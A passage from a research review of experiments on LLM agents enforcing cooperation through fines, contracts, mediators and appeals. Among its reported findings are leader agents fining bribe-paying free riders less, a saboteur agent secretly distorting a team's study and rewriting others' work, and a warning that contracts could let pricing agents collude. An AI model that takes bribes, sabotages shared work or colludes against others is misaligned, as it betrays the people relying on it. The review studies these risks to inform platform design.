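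In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to penalize another member three tokens or reward them one.

Models that reason at length before answering did worse than ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than people in a similar experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Two of the reasoning models had only one run each because they were expensive to run. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward. This preference could be useful when attribution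 is poor, because a misdirected punishment destroys four tokens, while a misdirected reward only moves one token from one agent to another.

The agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) had less choice, because their prompts told them which strategy to follow, such as cooperating and punishing defectors, or defecting until punished. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B ate out in two groups that split the bill, so ordering an expensive meal counted as defection. After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random and copied the other agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how far ahead the other agent was. A lead of 3 points gives a 95% chance of copying.

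When the model set how much a punished agent lost, the defecting strategy took over in both starting populations. Strategies that punish displaced it when the researchers fixed that loss at three or six times the punisher's own loss. The evidence is preliminary, since there were only six simulations of ten meals each. Because the agents followed scripts, it mainly shows that the size of a penalty matters, so a platform shouldn't leave that size to a model.

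### Enforcers that take bribes

If one agent does all the punishing, a dishonest agent can try to influence it. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which one of five agents, the leader, could fine the others. Each agent received 10 points in each of 15 rounds and decided how many to contribute. In some games, members could also offer the leader private payments. In some of those, a scripted free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings, but told some leaders to put the group's earnings first.

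Leaders running GPT-5.6 Luna were more lenient toward free riders that offered payments. Without public disclosure, self-interested leaders fined them an average of 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 for free riders that offered nothing. Among leaders told to put the group first, the figures were 0.7 and 2.3. The rules didn't require this leniency, since a leader could accept a payment and still impose a fine.

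The table shows the group's average earnings per round. They would be 50 if nobody contributed and nobody paid a fine, and 125 if everyone contributed everything.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna, leader out for itself | GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | Claude Haiku 5.5, leader out for itself | Claude Haiku 5.5, group first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private payments | 92.5 | 97.2 | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Private payments allowed | 84.7 | 91.8 | 73.7 | 63.2 |
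| With the paying free rider | 72.2 | 74.7 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| With the paying free rider and public disclosure | 61.2 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 56.2 |

Members running Claude Haiku 5.5 seldom offered payments, but their groups still earned less. Baltaji and Varshney attribute this partly to excessive fines. Each point contributed added between 0.5 and 2.5 points to the group's total, depending on the version of the game, while each point of fines removed one. Where cooperation was least profitable, a one-point fine had to raise contributions by two points to break even. Telling these leaders to put the group first didn't help. Their groups earned 65.6, compared with 83.3 under self-interested leaders.

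Publishing everyone's contributions, offers to the leader and fines was supposed to discourage corruption. With the free rider present, it lowered earnings in all four columns, although the drop from 74.7 to 72.1 could be due to chance. In the Luna groups with self-interested leaders, adding the free rider lowered earnings by 14.8% without disclosure, almost entirely because the free rider itself didn't contribute. With disclosure, earnings fell by 22.0%, and more than half of that drop came from fines and from lower contributions by other members, who could see that somebody was paying for leniency and getting it. The researchers published all this information together, so it is unclear whether publishing only the leader's decisions would have done the same harm.

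Being watched also affects punishers. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people placed more trust in those who had paid to punish unfairness, and punishment fell by 16% when nobody would see it. An agent that punishes to look trustworthy has a reason to punish even when the evidence is weak. Testers should therefore include runs in which other agents can't see who punished.

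### A saboteur on the team

In the informal experiment *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, the agents had no formal sanctions and invented their own. Six agents running gpt-5.1-codex-mini worked on a study of random networks. In six of the eleven runs, the experimenter secretly instructed one agent to distort the results and presented those instructions as scientific standards.

The other agents usually objected first. In one run, the coordinator ordered the saboteur six times to fix its work, and the team eventually left the saboteur's data out and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator wrote a program that automatically reversed the saboteur's changes, the saboteur wrote one that altered everyone else's, and both kept improving their programs. When the saboteur was the team's auditor, its corrupted version remained at the end.

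Six runs with one model and one task can't show how often any of this would happen, but they suggest that testers should record separately whether observers identify the right agent and whether they recognise an offence. In these runs, the team often knew exactly which agent had made a change but accepted it because the agent had documented it as a sound method.

### How little these experiments reveal about attribution

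In separate experiments by Teo, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, and Baltaji and Varshney, the punishing agents saw exactly what the others had done. So did those in *Outraged AI* and in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), in which a model learns that its partner kept 50 points and can spend 6 to take 30 away. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did change the agents' labels every round, so an agent could punish a free rider immediately but couldn't recognise it later.

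One part of *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) went to the opposite extreme. Five agents saw how many defections had occurred in earlier matches but not who had defected, and they could respond only by defecting themselves. *Audit Without Verification* comes closer to varying attribution, since the agents' accuracy depended on where the fault was, but its reported results concern naming the source rather than punishing it. In the simulated town, the researchers varied how often the system upheld reports, but not whom it blamed.

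The Bonn experiment with people would be easy to adapt. Testers could give language-model agents similarly unreliable contribution figures and see whether the agents punish more as the evidence gets worse, as people did. Teo's results suggest the agents might not behave like people even when the evidence is perfect.

### Why a result may not last

In early 2025, reasoning models seemed to free-ride while non-reasoning models cooperated. A year later, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models almost always defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The two studies used different games, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a platform that chose non-reasoning models because they cooperate may be relying on a difference that no longer exists.

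Behaviour can also differ between models in the same family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model Teo tested punished high contributors, while the 32-billion-parameter one punished low contributors. None of the models Teo tested defected more in a known final round, but Teo cites a benchmark of 25 other models in which cooperation collapsed in the final round. Cooperation in that benchmark also differed 48-fold between models.

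Changing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its model. Jung and colleagues found that several reasoning models became more willing to reciprocate after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. A platform should therefore repeat its test whenever it changes the enforcer's model or instructions, and regularly with the agents that operators are using. It can also run the enforcement system on real activity without imposing penalties, and have its own agents commit harmless offences to see whom the system blames. These checks measure how accurately the system assigns blame under real conditions, but not how agents react to punishment.

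### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to sustain cooperation without a separate power to punish. Six models played four games against each other: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other.

Under a contract, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each one does. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they agree that a lone defector pays its partner 2, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1.

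Under mediation, agents can let a third party act for them according to a rule it announces beforehand. For example, it might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. In the experiments, the agents themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

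| Arrangement | What it needs to know | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | What those partners did before | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | What a stranger did to others | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's past partners | The same, plus how those others had behaved | 23% | – |
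| Mediation | Who delegated | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | What each agent did | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst of these, and giving agents the extra history made it worse. This is a problem for the theory, because observers need that history to tell a justified refusal from a defection. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

All the records in these games were accurate, so the ranking could change with a faulty detector. Mediation should be affected least, because the mediator acts for the agents and doesn't need to find out afterwards what they did. But agents have to give up control to a third party they trust. Repeated play between two agents needs no attribution, but in a larger group the agents have to identify the defector.

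Contracts need as much information as fines do, but their errors harm the group less. In the example above, suppose the record independently gets each agent's action wrong with probability m. Cooperating then improves an agent's expected payment by only (1 − 2m) times the agreed amount. Since defecting gains 1 before any payment, the agreed amount must exceed 1/(1 − 2m), which is 1.67 when m is 20%. A mistaken payment is unfair to the agent that makes it, but the money stays in the group because the other agent receives it.

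The comparison didn't include costly punishment, so it can't show that contracts work better than fines. A platform could add contracts and mediation to its own simulation. It should also monitor what the agents agree to, since Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could help agents collude against everyone else. For instance, sellers' pricing agents could sign a contract that penalises any agent that cuts its price. *Institutional AI* (2026) addresses that risk in simulated markets with explicit rules that somebody outside the models enforces.

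### Notice, appeal and speed

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the rules around a sanction matter more than the amount of punishment. It points out that individually well-behaved agents can still produce harmful results as a group, through free-riding, overuse of shared resources or cascades of punishment, so it proposes testing agents together with the institution that governs them. It also says sanctions should be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

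On a platform, an interpretable sanction would come with a notice of which act it punishes and under which rule. Without that notice, an innocent agent can't point to the evidence that clears it, and a guilty one may not learn what to stop doing. A right of appeal would help make the sanction legitimate, and to be able to reverse it, the platform would have to keep records of everything it took away. In a poster about the paper, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues add that humans should have a say in the values built into such institutions as long as humans bear the consequences. This supports letting a person decide serious appeals.

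In the five-agent example, the detector leads to 48 correct penalties and 32 wrongful ones after 100 offences by A. Suppose that every punished agent appeals, and that the reviewer overturns 75% of the wrongful penalties and 5% of the correct ones. About 46 correct penalties and 8 wrongful ones remain, so the correct share rises from 60% to 85%. A's expected penalty per offence falls only from 0.48L to 0.46L, so appeals weaken deterrence very little. This works only if the reviewer has evidence that the detector lacked.

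Notice, appeals and human review slow enforcement down. An agent that offends once a minute could commit 60 more offences during an hour's notice. Guilty agents will also tend to appeal if they lose nothing by appealing, and in the example the reviewer would have to hear 80 cases for every 100 offences. Agents can act much faster than people can review their cases, so a platform that waited for a human decision before stopping an agent would often act too late.

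A platform can avoid much of the delay by blocking the disputed action and sending the notice immediately, then hearing the appeal before it takes a deposit or lowers a rating. It could also charge an appeal fee that honest agents can afford and refund it if the appeal succeeds. Innocent agents would still lose work while blocked. To decide whether that loss is acceptable, the testers can run the simulation with and without appeals and compare the offences committed during the delay with the wrongful penalties that appeals reverse.
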